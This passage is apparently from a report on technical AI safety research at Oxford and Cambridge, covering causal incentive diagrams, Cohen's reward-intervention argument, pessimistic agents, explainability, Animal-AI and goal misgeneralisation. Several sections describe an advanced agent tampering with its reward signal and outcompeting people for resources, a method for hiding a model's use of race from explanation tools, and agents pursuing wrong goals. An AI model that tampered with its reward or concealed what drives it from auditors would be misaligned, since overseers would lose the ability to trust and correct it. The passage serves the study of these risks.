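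The framework also handles counterfactuals, such as what a newcomer that entered and lost money would have earned had it known. Since a game may have several equilibria, an answer may have to take the form "in every equilibrium, this change would raise the agent's expected payoff". The method requires the same causal knowledge as the simpler diagrams and an assumption about how each agent chooses. Hammond and colleagues released software for the calculations and applied the framework to insurance pricing. They linked this choice to the informal causal chains that Britain's financial regulator uses to assess policies.

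### Why an advanced agent might seize its own reward

Cohen worked with Osborne and Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike's former supervisor, on agents far more capable than any in existence. Their 2022 paper in *AI Magazine*, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, makes a general argument about an agent that learns its goal from its observations and plans how to achieve it.

Suppose a supervisor watches the parcel robot and types a score out of ten after each round of work. The score appears on a screen, and the robot reads it with a camera. Two hypotheses fit everything the robot has seen. One is that its reward is the supervisor's score, and the other is that its reward is whatever number reaches the camera. The argument rests on six assumptions:

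1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does. It will therefore consider the camera hypothesis.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and probably acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. An experiment that distinguishes the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
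5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to an experiment. The robot can hold a card with a 10 on it in front of the camera. Suppose honest work earns 7 points a round and 1,000 rounds remain. If the supervisor hypothesis is true, the robot loses 7 points by experimenting for one round. If the camera hypothesis is true, it can earn 10 points in every round, which is 3,000 more in total than honest work would earn. Even if the robot gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1 per cent, the expected gain is 30 points and the expected loss is about 7.

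When the robot tries it, it receives a reward of 10. This result refutes the supervisor hypothesis, under which the reward would have matched the score on the screen. Nothing could refute the camera hypothesis, because every reward comes through the camera. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate a message from the thing it refers to.

Under the last two assumptions, cheating leads to catastrophe. Once the robot relies on the card, it can lose its reward only if somebody takes the card away. It can always make this a little less likely by adding defences, which use energy and materials. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. The fifth assumption does not hold for a robot that can only move parcels, but Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning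 Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that internet access would make many more complex actions possible.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Cohen*, Cohen extends the conclusion beyond numerical rewards to any physical system whose output an agent treats as information about its goal. An agent that infers what people want from their choices, as in Evans's research at FHI, also depends on such a system and could tamper with what it observes.

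### Objections and replies

The main objection is that agents trained with reward do not necessarily aim at reward. Training strengthens whatever led to rewarded actions, which could be an interest in moving parcels. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what he cares about. Likewise, an advanced agent might understand exactly how its reward arises and still not tamper with the camera. Hear This Idea's 2023 interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* covers this objection.

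Cohen replies that, whatever its deeper motive, an agent is deliberately maximising reward if it succeeds in many unfamiliar environments by working out from its rewards what counts as success and then pursuing that. Critics respond with the example of a video-game player who wants a high score but would never cheat. This player behaves exactly like a reward maximiser until cheating becomes possible.

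The critics are right that good performance in training does not show which kind of agent training has produced. The remaining disagreement is about the third assumption, whether training can give an agent a strong enough bias towards the intended goal. Cohen and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that it can, but no experiment that could settle the question. Even if the critics' objection is correct, it does not guarantee safety. Some critics accept that an agent with other goals might seize control of its reward to stop further training from changing those goals.

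Critics also asked how tampering would lead to disaster. An agent with few possible actions, or one that ignores the distant future, has much less reason to compete with people for energy. Cohen accepts that the conclusion is conditional. LawZero's page *Michael Cohen* limits it to advanced systems that learn how the world works and use that knowledge to plan far ahead, and describes his research mainly as a search for agents that violate the argument's assumptions.

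The 2022 paper raises concerns about five existing proposals: agents that care only about the near future, agents that imitate people, risk-averse agents, agents that infer rewards from behaviour, and "quantilizers", which choose at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had earlier described, in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), an agent that eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world affects its reward. In terms of Carey's diagrams, no path runs from its actions through the outside world to its utility. They proved this under a formal assumption, which they tested empirically.

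### An agent that expects the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism about unknown unknowns inspires conservatism*, proposed a different remedy, and FHI helped to fund it. Their agent has many models of how the world might work and gives each a probability. It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps those at the top until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest value of

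min *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>ν</sub>,

where *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>ν</sub> is the reward to expect from policy π if model ν is true, and the minimum is over the models it has kept. In other words, it judges each policy by the worst result that any of those models predicts.

Suppose the parcel robot's usual route earns 6 points a trip, and it considers a shortcut that nobody has tried:

| Model of the shortcut | Probability | Points per trip |
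|---|---|---|
| Quick and clear | 70% | 8 |
| Slightly obstructed | 29% | 7 |
| Slippery, and the robot breaks | 1% | −50 |

An ordinary agent takes the shortcut because it earns 7.13 points on average. A mildly pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 also takes it, because the first two models already reach the threshold and the worse of them predicts 7 points. At β = 0.995 the agent also keeps the third model and stays on the usual route.

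An agent this cautious would learn little on its own, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent can let the mentor act instead. If the mentor uses the shortcut safely many times, the robot drops the slippery model as too improbable and starts using the shortcut too. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability that it defers falls towards zero.

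They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like, never cause an event of a given complexity that has not happened before. The designers don't have to specify which events are bad. The guarantee rules out covering the camera, for example, because the mentor has never done it.

In the card example, honest work is worth 7,000 points over 1,000 rounds under either hypothesis, while trying the card is worth 6,993 if the supervisor hypothesis is true. As long as the robot keeps that hypothesis among its models, experimenting has a worse worst case than working, so the robot keeps working. The 2022 argument does not apply to this agent because it does not experiment just to pursue an expected gain.

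A very pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented benefits as well as unprecedented disasters, so it will pass up many good ideas that its mentor has never tried. The theorem guarantees only that the agent will perform at least as well as the mentor, and it offers no protection against harm that the mentor causes. A higher β protects against more kinds of event but requires the agent's plans to do well under more models, and the theorem does not specify what level is enough for a particular danger.

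The biggest drawback is the amount of computation required. Cohen and Hutter acknowledged that they had no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, since the calculation is feasible only with very simple models. They offered the design as an ideal for others to approximate.

In his doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) applied the same principle to an agent that imitates a demonstrator. If the demonstrator is very unlikely to cause some event, the theorem also bounds the probability that the imitator causes it, even if the imitator learns as it acts and can never restart.

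Both agents need good estimates of their own uncertainty, so Cohen also developed a faster version of Gaussian processes, a standard method for making predictions with error estimates. The basic method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. For 100,000 points, it needs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, ignoring constant factors, while Cohen's version needs a few million at most. Cohen's version predicted significantly better than another fast method on standard tests, and it is the most immediately usable result in the thesis.

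### Work in 2025 and 2026

Cohen has gained prominent collaborators on his theory since leaving Oxford for a postdoc at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 he, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published a paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, where Orseau and Armstrong had presented theirs in 2016. In April 2026 Ebtekar and Cohen followed it with *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, which cites the 2022 argument about reward and Carey and Everitt's paper on shutdown.

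It also cites *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, which connects the two lines more directly. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward process. With the parcel robot, one would look for a path from its actions through the number at the camera to its reward.

The causal research spread through universities and DeepMind. In July 2023 a tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, listed 13 members of their Causal Incentives Working Group. Five were at Oxford, two at Google DeepMind, and the rest at other universities. None was listed under FHI, which by then had been losing researchers for three years.

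Osborne has since founded the Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford. Its work, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Maike Osborne*, is about people's uncertainty over AI systems, whereas Cohen's pessimistic agents reason about their own uncertainty. Osborne wants evaluators to estimate a system's abilities repeatedly from limited and expensive tests, choosing each test for what it would teach them. A safety claim should include its assumptions and an expiry date, because developers keep updating the system. Osborne is particularly interested in whether, and how soon, such methods could detect AI systems speeding up the development of their successors.

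## CFI's technical projects: explaining predictions and testing agents like animals

CFI had machine learning researchers in its leadership from the start, whereas FHI's links with Oxford's machine learning departments depended mostly on individual students. Zoubin Ghahramani was CFI's deputy director, and Adrian Weller, who worked with him in Cambridge's Department of Engineering, ran CFI's Trust and Transparency project. A second technical project, Animal-AI, tested artificial agents on tasks from research into animal behaviour. Three of its six original authors worked at CFI's branch at Imperial College London.

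### Trust and Transparency

The University of Cambridge's *AI trust & transparency* describes three strands of Weller's project:

- *transparency*: ways to make the reasons for a system's predictions or decisions intelligible to people;
- *reliability*: methods that guarantee good performance in conditions unlike those of training, or that let a system detect such conditions, raise an alert and switch to a fallback mode;
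- *trustworthiness*: whether systems should be able to infer people's beliefs and goals, which could help them work with people but also help them deceive and manipulate.

Weller had spent many years trading for investment banks and hedge funds, and the dangers he described in public were mostly ones that already existed. In a 2018 article from the University of Cambridge, he cited the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to an unusually large sell order and US shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. He also argued that when courts use a system, people must be able to ask why it reached its conclusion. A defendant contesting a decision, a developer fixing a fault and an investigator examining a car accident would each need a different kind of explanation.

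Weller already had fellowships in Engineering and at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, so he did not need CFI for a job. CFI gave him research money from the Leverhulme Trust and easier access to philosophers. In 2019, for instance, he and two Cambridge philosophers, Stephen Cave and Rune Nyrup, published a paper on the motivations and risks of machine ethics.

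His best-documented student is Umang Bhatt. The slides for Bhatt's 2022 talk, *Algorithmic Transparency in Machine Learning*, list four affiliations: doctoral candidate at Cambridge, student at the Turing Institute, student fellow at CFI and research fellow at Harvard. DeepMind paid for some of his work through CFI. By 2025 he had a post at New York University and an associate fellowship at CFI, according to the slides for a later talk, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. He has since joined the faculty at Cambridge.

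In July 2026 Weller listed eight doctoral students, two of whom he supervised jointly with machine learning researchers. Since Weller belonged to both CFI and Engineering, he could connect a student to both without a second supervisor. It is therefore hard to tell from his supervision alone which students had a practical tie to CFI, though Bhatt's fellowship is clear evidence of one.

### What organisations did with explanations

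Companies and regulators often present explanations as a way to be open with the people an algorithm affects. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) examined whether organisations used them this way. They interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations and presented the results at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2020.

In one set of interviews, the company Fiddler Labs, whose staff included one of the authors, asked about 20 data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools what they would want from such tools. The second set, with about 30 people at roughly 20 organisations, was about who received explanations and for what purpose. About a third of these people were executives, half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

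All the tools in use explained single predictions. Nobody reported deploying a method that explained a model as a whole.

| Type of explanation | Question it answers | A use in practice | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Which inputs mattered most? | Checking a model that assesses loans | Borrowers did not see the explanations |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would alter the result? | Finding errors in applications for Medicare, the US health insurance scheme | The suggested change may be impossible |
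| Influential examples | Which training cases mattered most? | Explaining car insurance prices | Slow, and kept returning the same unusual drivers |

The engineers who had built the models received most of the explanations and used them to find faults. For a system that monitored drivers' faces, engineers at one company had trained one network to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks. Heatmaps showed that the second network was also using the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. This helped the engineers but not the drivers.

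Bhatt and colleagues found several reasons for the gap. Organisations treated experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation, but the tools' explanations often conflicted with it. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and others could leak private training data. Many organisations had also never decided why they wanted explanations. Bhatt and colleagues recommended that organisations first identify who will receive the explanation, then ask those people what they need to know and how they will use the explanation.

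The sample was not representative. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice and employed three of the study's authors. These organisations were probably more interested in openness than most, so the gap elsewhere may have been wider. The study also describes practice in 2019, before companies began deploying large language models widely. Bhatt and Weller both gave CFI as an affiliation, but the study's main contribution is a set of interviews, so it is not a technical output as defined earlier.

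Explanations can also mislead. In 2020, Dimanov, Bhatt, Jamnik and Weller demonstrated a way to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature such as race. They adjusted the model's parameters so that its predictions stayed almost the same but explanation tools gave the feature very little importance. This worked against several explanation methods and on cases that they had not used in the adjustment. In his talk, Bhatt concluded that a regulator should not accept such explanations as proof that a model is fair.

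### Explaining why a model is unsure

Explaining a prediction is of little use if the prediction is close to a guess. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) proposed explaining the model's uncertainty instead in such cases. They designed their method, counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations (CLUE), for Bayesian neural networks, which Farquhar studied in Oxford, but it works with any model whose uncertainty changes smoothly with its inputs.

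A model can be uncertain because the data are ambiguous, as when two borrowers with identical records behave differently, or because it was trained on too few similar cases. More data can help only with the second problem. For both kinds of uncertainty, CLUE searches for the smallest realistic change to the input that would make the model confident.

The obvious approach is to change the input directly, in whatever direction reduces uncertainty fastest. With a blurred handwritten digit, this tends to produce a pattern of specks that looks meaningless to a person but makes the network confident. With a loan application, an unrestricted search might recommend an age of −10. Antorán and colleagues avoided such results with a second network, a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an input into a short code and a decoder that turns codes back into inputs. They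 trained it on real data so that its outputs would look like real cases. CLUE then works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the original input *x*₀ into a code *z*.
2. The decoder turns *z* back into an input *x*.
3. The model makes a prediction for *x*, and the program measures its uncertainty, *H*.
4. The program adds a penalty *d*(*x*, *x*₀) for the distance between the new input and the original.
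5. It adjusts *z* slightly to reduce the total, *H* + *d*, and returns to step 2.

The loop stops when the total has almost stopped falling, or after 35 rounds. The program then shows the user which features differ between *x*₀ and the final *x*, leaving out small changes.

Take a 22-year-old with £40,000 in savings who applies for a loan. The model gives a 50 per cent probability of repayment. Let *H* be the entropy of the prediction, which is 0.69 for an even split and near zero for a confident answer. The distance penalty is 0.02 for each year of age and 0.01 for each £1,000 of savings. With invented probabilities, four of the inputs that the search might consider are:

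| Applicant | Probability of repayment | Uncertainty | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22, £40,000 (original) | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Age 22, £10,000 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Age 32, £40,000 | 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Age 45, £40,000 | 99% | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The third applicant has the lowest total, so the explanation is that the model would be confident if the applicant were ten years older. A loan officer would learn that the model is uncertain because the applicant is young, and a developer might check whether the training data include enough young people with large savings. The search was not limited to approvals, so if the poorer applicant's total had been lowest, the explanation would have described a confident rejection.

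Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on people using two datasets, one on law students' performance and one on criminal defendants' reoffending. In each question, the participants, all graduate students in machine learning, saw a case on which the model was uncertain and a similar one on which it was confident, then predicted whether it would be confident about a third. In one question, the uncertain case was a white man under 25 who had reoffended and had one earlier conviction, and the confident case was a black man under 25 with a clean record. The third case was a Hispanic man under 25, also with a clean record.

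Four groups of ten answered 18 questions each. The groups differed only in how the researchers had chosen the confident case:

| Source of the confident case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| A person's choice of a similar case | 62% |
| Random choice | 62% |
| Direct change to the input | 53% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent. CLUE's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small groups, although Antorán and colleagues acknowledged that their design might violate an assumption of their statistical tests. The participants were not loan officers or judges, and nobody measured whether CLUE improved real decisions. An explanation could help people predict when a model will be uncertain without helping them decide what to do about a borrower.

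In tests on artificial data, where the researchers could calculate the true uncertainty, CLUE did best on images of 784 pixels, but a rival method that replaces individual features did better on the law school data, which had only four features.

A single explanation can also miss other changes that would work just as well, so *δ-CLUE* (2021) returns a varied set of changes, all within a chosen distance of the original code. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a method that summarises CLUE's explanations for people who audit a model.

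### Handing decisions to people

Weller's reliability strand also concerned when a machine should leave a decision to a person. In research that Bhatt described in 2022, he, Varun Babbar and Weller had a model present a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set, instead of its single best guess. In its simplest form, the set is

Γ(*x*) = {*y* : *P*(*y* | *x*) ≥ τ},

which means every answer *y* whose probability is at least τ. If a model gives "cat" 60 per cent, "fox" 25 per cent, "dog" 12 per cent and everything else less than 3 per cent, a threshold of 10 per cent produces a list of three. Methods known as conformal prediction choose the threshold so that the list leaves out the right answer no more often than a set limit.

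In difficult cases the list can grow too long to be useful. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller therefore trained the system to pass some cases to a human expert without suggestions. They proved that this shortens the lists in the remaining cases. In their user study, people found the combined scheme more useful and reported more trust in it, and the team of human and machine made fewer mistakes. The gain in accuracy is more important than the gain in trust, because people can also come to trust an unreliable system.

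### An arena for artificial animals

Animal-AI began with a problem in how researchers tested reinforcement learning agents. By 2019 such agents had beaten people at Go and StarCraft, but researchers usually tested an agent on the game it had trained on, or a close variation, so a good score could reflect tricks that worked nowhere else. Comparative psychologists, who study how different species behave and think, face a similar problem. A rat that finds the food in a maze may have remembered where it has already looked, or it may have smelled the food. The psychologists therefore remove clues such as smell and often count only the animal's first attempt.

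*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a virtual laboratory built on the same principles. The agent is a ball in a fenced square arena 40 times as wide as itself. It sees through one camera, knows its own speed, and can only move forwards or backwards and turn. Researchers furnish the arena with walls, ramps and tunnels, as well as boxes and other objects that the agent can push. The agent gains points from green and yellow balls, which represent food, and loses points from red balls and coloured patches of floor. It also loses a little for every moment that passes. Researchers can switch off the lights, which blacks out the agent's view.

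A small experiment showed why the choice of test matters. Beyret and colleagues trained one agent on many versions of a simple maze with four rooms. They trained another with the same algorithm in arenas with randomly placed walls but no mazes. They then tested both on four types of maze:

| Test | Agent trained on four-room mazes | Agent trained on random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 99% | 64% |
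| Nine rooms | 78% | 70% |
| Irregular maze | 55% | 53% |
| Circular maze | 41% | 39% |

The maze-trained agent appeared to have almost mastered navigation on the first test, but on the last two it did barely better than an agent that had never seen a maze during training.

### The 2019 competition

The team used its environment for a public competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. In their announcement, Crosby and Beyret wrote that AI had made great progress on the hard problems and that "it is now time to tackle the easy ones." About 60 teams spent four months training agents. They could build any training arena they liked but knew little about the 900 tests, which were three versions of each of 300 tasks. When they submitted an agent, they learned only how many tests it had passed.

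*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) compares the entries with a simple program the organisers wrote by hand. The program steered towards the colours of food and away from the colours of danger, and had no memory or ability to plan. The "average" column covers only entries that beat this program overall.

| Category | What the agent has to do | Simple program | Best score | Average |
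|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Deal with one type of object at a time | 56.7% | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| Y-mazes | Choose between two visible rewards | 72.5% | 88.4% | 76.3% |
| Detours | Move away from food to get round a barrier | 0% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| Radial mazes | Search several arms without repeating any | 7.4% | 51.9% | 30.5% |
| Spatial elimination | Work out where food must be from where it is not | 0% | 25.9% | 14.3% |
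| Delayed gratification | Pass up food now for more later | 32.1% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| Support and gravity | Predict where falling food will land | 40.7% | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| Object permanence | Find food that has moved out of sight | 0% | 25.6% | 8.0% |
| Numerosity | Choose the larger quantity | 41.1% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Tool use | Move objects to reach food | 0.8% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Weak generalisation | Cope with new colours and odd layouts | 26.7% | 54.4% | 35.0% |
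| Internal models | Carry on when the lights go out | 28.9% | 57.8% | 40.5% |

Object permanence is the knowledge that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. Chicks a few days old show it. In the arena, food might roll behind one of two barriers, and an agent with object permanence should look behind that barrier, even if the other is closer. The best entry passed about a quarter of these tests.

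In three categories the average entry did worse than the simple program. The organisers could explain the result for gravity. Many agents had trained only with food on the ground and failed to recognise food in the upper half of their view. They had learned to associate food with the floor, which their developers had probably never intended.

The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, repeatedly trained an agent, watched how it behaved and changed its training. For example, he gave it a small reward for moving upwards so that it would look for ramps. This probably helped in tests that required climbing, but it makes the score harder to interpret. A high score reflects an agent's learning algorithm, its training arenas and its developer's guesses about the tests, and the competition could not separate their effects.

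### Comparisons with children and animals

Beyret and colleagues had written that people pass nearly all the tests. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, checked this with 52 children aged six to ten, who played 40 of the tasks as an online game at home. The researchers compared the children with 30 agents from the competition and left out any child or agent that had failed two of the four easiest tasks.

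On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the agents 34 per cent. The best agent earned 49 per cent. Children and agents scored about the same at reaching food in an open space and choosing between visible rewards, but the children did significantly better on all eight other levels, including those that tested detours and object permanence. Both groups did badly at using tools.

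The children scored well below what "nearly all" would suggest. Their score is not directly comparable with that claim, because it counts points instead of passes, and points fall with time, so nobody can earn all of them. But the average child also scored below the average pass mark. At least six children passed each task, so every task was possible. Some tasks may be harder on a screen than they look, or adults might have done much better.

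The children had twice as long as the agents for each task, to allow for slower reactions and poorer images. The extra time could explain some of their lead, but probably not their advantage in finding hidden food, which depends more on looking in the right place. Voudouris and colleagues also found that the agents' scores changed sharply when the walls, floor and ceiling of a simple task had unusual colours. An agent that understood the task would have ignored the colours, so this is good evidence that the agents relied on shortcuts.

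The competition was originally meant to compare AI with animals. In *Challenge Accepted*, McGill, Beyret and Halina (2019) promised direct comparisons, but no animal took part. The organisers knew that some species could solve physical versions of the tasks, from nematode worms for the easiest to crows and chimpanzees for the hardest. But a crow using a real stick and an agent pushing a virtual box differ in too many ways for their scores to be directly comparable. In 2022 Voudouris and colleagues still described the comparison as indirect and hoped that animals would later play the game with joysticks or touchscreens.

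### Evaluation research since 2024

The competition tested agents from 2019, most of which were networks that had learned about the world only by moving around such arenas. *Articulated Animal AI*, a 2024 project inspired by it, describes the competition's results as disappointing but presents its own version for an agent with limbs.

In February 2025 the original team also released a major update, described in *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025). It added buttons, food dispensers and a player who could be a hedgehog, a panda or a pig. Researchers can now hold the agent still while it watches events. In one test of object permanence, the agent sees a green ball drop behind a wall and only then can go to look for it. The library had grown from 900 tasks to include more than 12,000 on object permanence and another 5,000 on what agents can do with objects.

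The team tested Dreamer-v3, then a leading reinforcement learning system, and reported that some experiments were still too difficult for the best systems. Matteo Mecattaf, who co-wrote the update, and his colleagues had also used the arena to test multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text. These models are trained mostly on human writing and pictures, which may already include descriptions of object permanence. The organisers have also published the original 900 tests, so a good score on them would now be weaker evidence of ability than it was in 2019.

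John Burden, the computer scientist CSER had recruited, and José Hernández-Orallo, a CSER research affiliate in 2025, helped write the update. By then Animal-AI had become a link between the two Cambridge centres.

Weller's group also evaluated language models. In a 2024 study, Katie Collins, then a member of the group, and her colleagues had people from students to professors use language models to help prove theorems. According to Bhatt, a co-author, participants who lacked confidence rated some incorrect answers as correct. User ratings can therefore overstate a model's quality, especially when they come from the people who most need its help. In 2026 Collins, now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Weller published work on how people reason about unfamiliar games and how language models judge games.

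### Existential-risk research, or work that would have happened anyway?

Some of Weller's research dealt with the same technical problems as work on catastrophic risk. His work on reliability concerned systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, as the agents from Gal's group did when they walked into lava on new grids. The paper on hidden unfairness showed that a model can pass inspection while using information it should ignore. This result is relevant to the fear that an advanced system might conceal its aims, although in the experiment the researchers did the concealing. Weller also advises CSER.

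But his colleagues in Engineering had been studying uncertainty before CFI existed. According to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering, Ghahramani's group launched the Automatic Statistician with money from Google two years before CFI opened. CLUE follows from this tradition. None of its five authors listed CFI as an affiliation, but they thanked it for passing on money to Bhatt and Weller. Microsoft supported the first author, Javier Antorán. Their examples were loans, reoffending and medical treatment. Much of Weller's other published work, on subjects such as face recognition and faster calculations on graphs, has no obvious connection with CFI's questions.

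CLUE would therefore probably have existed in some form without CFI, though perhaps without Bhatt. CFI's influence is easier to see in the interviews with organisations and the papers with philosophers, which a machine learning group working alone would have been less likely to produce. It was reasonable for CFI to fund both kinds of work because its remit had always extended beyond catastrophe, but a method for explaining loan decisions is not existential-risk research.

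Animal-AI depended much more on CFI. The 2019 paper lists the centre as an affiliation for all six authors. They included a psychologist and a philosopher of science in Cambridge and computer scientists in London and Valencia, who would have had little reason to form a team without the centre. Crosby and colleagues acknowledged only one source of funding, CFI's Leverhulme grant.

Animal-AI's connection with existential risk is weaker. Crosby and colleagues presented the tests as a step towards agents with general intelligence like that of animals. Someone worried about advanced AI could object that the competition encourages people to build the more general agents they fear. They could also welcome it, because preparing for a system's abilities is hard without a way to measure them, and the tests exposed weaknesses that ordinary game scores had not shown. The 2019 and 2020 papers are not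 joint papers by the definition used here, because Animal-AI was not a collaboration with a machine learning department in Cambridge. Its Cambridge authors in 2019 came from psychology and from the history and philosophy of science, and its machine learning expertise came from Imperial and Valencia.

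## CSER and David Krueger's laboratory in Cambridge

CSER, Cambridge's other centre, took up technical work on AI later than CFI. The technical fellowship in its joint centre with FHI had gone to Jan Leike in Oxford. John Burden, who arrived in 2020, seems to have been CSER's own first technical AI researcher. In 2021 David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, was starting a laboratory in the Department of Engineering. He became a CSER affiliate and co-wrote two influential papers on how an AI system can come to pursue the wrong objective.

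### CSER's technical work before 2021

Burden joined a project on whether more general AI systems are also more dangerous. According to CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the project, and Burden took its postdoctoral post on 1 July 2020, while finishing a doctorate at the University of York. The Future of Life Institute funded the project, recommending a grant of $220,000.

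The project measured generality separately from performance. For example, in a test with ten kinds of task, each at ten levels of difficulty, one system might pass the three easiest levels of every kind and another might pass all ten levels of three kinds. Both pass 30 of the 100 tasks, but the first is more general and the second is more capable within its range. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked which combination of generality and capability is safer, how generality relates to computing resources, and whether AI could advance by becoming broader rather than through an explosion in performance.

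These questions are close to CFI's evaluation research, to which Burden and Hernández-Orallo also contributed. The project's computer science expertise came from York and from Hernández-Orallo, who had been based in Valencia. Neither of the project's leaders came from a machine learning department in Cambridge. By January 2025 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed Burden as a former senior research associate.

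### Krueger's laboratory and its funding

Krueger did his graduate work in Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio was one of his supervisors. After consulting for FHI in 2016, he kept working with Leike, and in 2018 they and four others published a research agenda on training agents with learned reward functions. By spring 2021 he had a faculty post in the Engineering department's Computational and Biological Learning Lab. In his lab profile, he said he broadly aimed to reduce the risk of extinction from out-of-control AI and was particularly interested in "reward gaming".

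The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021) lists up to $200,000 for Krueger's students and computing. Adam Gleave, who assessed the application, thought that only one university laboratory, at Berkeley, had a critical mass of people in technical AI safety, and that students elsewhere who cared about safety often had to work on something else. He estimated that a specialised laboratory would save each student six months to a year of catching up after their doctorate.

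There were also practical reasons. Cambridge made Krueger its offer after many student funding deadlines had passed, and overseas students had few other sources of money. The lab he was joining had only about two graphics processors per student, spread across many small machines.

Jaan Tallinn, CSER's co-founder, gave much more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,000,000 from him for Krueger's new laboratory. In the same round he gave $145,000 to CSER and $37,000 to a charity's collaboration with it. Open Philanthropy recommended another $250,000 for the laboratory over four years.

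The two funds had agreed that the first $120,000 of any Survival and Flourishing money for Krueger would go to the Long-Term Future Fund, which reduces the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution to $80,000. The three sources gave at least $1.33 million if they paid everything they announced. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy also recommended $14.5 million for alignment projects, including Krueger's work on truthful and honest AI.

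One of Krueger's doctoral students was Lauro Langosco, whom Open Philanthropy profiles among the researchers it supports. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, also at Cambridge, wrote papers with Krueger and Langosco. The group also took interns, including Karim Abdel Sadek, who according to the ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* was looking for ways to prevent goal misgeneralisation, the subject of Langosco's best-known paper.

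CIFAR's *David Krueger* describes Krueger as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and dates his Canadian research chair to 2025, so his Cambridge post lasted about four years at most. He had also been a research director at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

### An agent that runs past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Its main example was CoinRun, the game used in the lava study by Gal's group, but with the enemies and other obstacles left in. The agent starts on the left and scores only by getting the coin, which is worth 10 points.

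In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and learned to reach the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin. It had apparently learned to go right, which in training had earned the same reward as going to the coin and was probably easier to learn.

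They produced the same kind of failure in three other settings:

| Setting | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys; reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

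In the last setting, the agent needed only half of the keys. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had.

The parcel robot earned a high score from a faulty reward function, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly even though its reward function was correct. The CoinRun agent did not lack skill, since an unskilled agent would have died or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues consider this kind of failure more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause far worse outcomes than an unskilled one.

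To make the distinction exact, they compared two explanations of an agent's path τ:

*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

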